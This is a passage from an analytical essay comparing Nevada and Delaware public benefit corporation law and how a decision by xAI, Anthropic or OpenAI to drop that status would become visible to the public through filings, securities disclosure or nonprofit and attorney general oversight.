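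The most important objection is that the public benefit corporation form constrains companies so little that losing it changes little. The best recent support for this objection is *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute by Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University. It compares three companies with different structures: Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation; OpenAI, which went from a nonprofit to a capped-profit hybrid and then to a public benefit corporation; and Anthropic, which combines that form with a trust. According to Lévesque, despite these differences, all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" when their missions conflict with their financial interests.

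xAI is not one of the three, so the report is no evidence about how its board behaved. Three companies that differ in much besides their legal form also make a small sample. The comparison can support the view that structure was not enough, but it can't show that structure made no difference.

Legal experts interviewed about Anthropic's share offering were not much more hopeful. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quotes them as saying that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. But one of them, Stavros Gadinis of UC Berkeley, gave an example where public benefit status could matter. When Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit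 corporation's board could have weighed other factors. The example is less useful for xAI, because Nevada lets directors of ordinary corporations weigh other interests too.

A better reply is to accept that the public benefit form is weak. If the form hardly affects what a company does, its value to the company is mostly reputational, and outdated information lets the company keep that reputation after it has given up the duties. Public notice of the change would end this undeserved credit, but it would not make the company's AI any safer, which would take other rules.

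### Delaware's weaker rules

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware companies, and Delaware makes less information available to outsiders than Nevada does. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires no special vote to end the status, so a company follows the ordinary procedure for amending its certificate. According to Open Casebook, the board must propose the amendment and holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must approve it.

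| | Nevada | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder vote to leave | Two-thirds of every class and series | A majority of outstanding shares, unless the company's certificate sets a higher bar |
| Benefit report | Every year | At least every two years |
| Who gets the report | Shareholders, and the public through the company's website | Shareholders only, unless the company's own rules require publication |
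| Stake a shareholder needs to sue | 2% of a class or series | 2% of all shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |

Section 363 of Delaware's corporation law used to require a two-thirds vote in some cases, according to an appendix in a guide posted by the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021). The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025) reports that Delaware made it easier in 2020 for publicly held companies to become public benefit corporations. Section 363 no longer contains any voting rule, so giving up that status seems to have become easier as well.

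The reporting rules matter because a missing report can be a warning. Someone who looked for a benefit report on xAI's website in the spring of 2025 and found none would have had reason to ask why. They would not normally expect to find one on a Delaware company's website, whether or not the company was still a public benefit corporation.

Delaware's naming rules can incidentally reveal that a company has given up public benefit corporation status. Only a company with that status may use "PBC" in its name in place of an ending such as "Inc.", so Anthropic, PBC and OpenAI Group PBC would presumably have to change their names if they gave it up. X.AI Corp. did not have "PBC" in its name, so it could end its status without a name change.

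### How a change would show at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders learned about Anthropic's certificate much as they learned about xAI's amendment. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained copies from the State of Delaware and shared them in a Google Drive folder, which Willison (2026) later found. The copies show that Anthropic changed the wording of its mission from "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in the 2021 version to "for the long term benefit of humanity" in every later version up to 2024. Lévesque also cites a Google Drive folder, rather than an Anthropic page, for the company's stated purpose.

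Volunteers like these can partly make up for a lack of notice. loops was analysing Anthropic's September 2026 amendment within weeks, while xAI's drew no public comment for more than a year. But volunteers can obtain only what the company files. The agreement that governs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, was not public in early October 2026, and neither was a voting agreement that may bind the trust. loops wanted Anthropic to publish both at once, arguing that the public has an interest in who controls increasingly capable AI.

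Anthropic's share offering led it to disclose much more, though slowly. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and the public version followed on 26 October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's public benefit purpose, the trust's power to elect a majority of the board, and a special share that gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

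Under Delaware's ordinary rule, the founders' votes would be enough to approve an amendment ending Anthropic's public benefit corporation status, unless its certificate requires more. The board would have to propose the amendment first, and directors chosen by the trust could refuse. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so this protection may not be absolute.

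Anthropic could hardly end its public benefit corporation status without announcing it, the way xAI did, because its shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). US securities rules require a listed company to publish details before its shareholders vote on a charter amendment, and to report most amendments within days.

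Listing also makes it easier for investors to sue. In a company this size, $2 million worth of shares is far less than 2 percent, so many investors could bring a claim that the board had failed to balance profit against the public benefit. Winning would be difficult because Delaware protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. In *Coming Soon*, the announcement of the AI Now report, Lévesque (2026) expects listing to weaken the incentive to put mission first but give shareholders and campaigners new ways to press for it.

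### How a change would show at OpenAI

As long as OpenAI Group has no listed shares, the public would most likely learn that it had dropped its public benefit corporation status from the nonprofit that controls it. Nonprofits have to file public documents with the tax authorities every year, and the foundation would have trouble leaving out that it had let the company drop the status. These filings arrive late, but they could reveal the change even if nobody thought to check the company's certificate of incorporation.

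State attorneys general have also been involved with OpenAI in a way they never were with xAI. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection to OpenAI's restructuring after reviewing it for more than a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's announcement, *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), credits Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, with prompting OpenAI to drop its plan to remove the nonprofit from oversight of the business.

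The attorneys general had that influence because OpenAI was a charity. Delaware's public benefit corporation law does not require a company to tell the attorney general that it is giving up the status. Any continuing duty on OpenAI to do so would have to come from charity law or from terms it accepted during the review. Even then, OpenAI would be notifying a government office, which might not tell the public.
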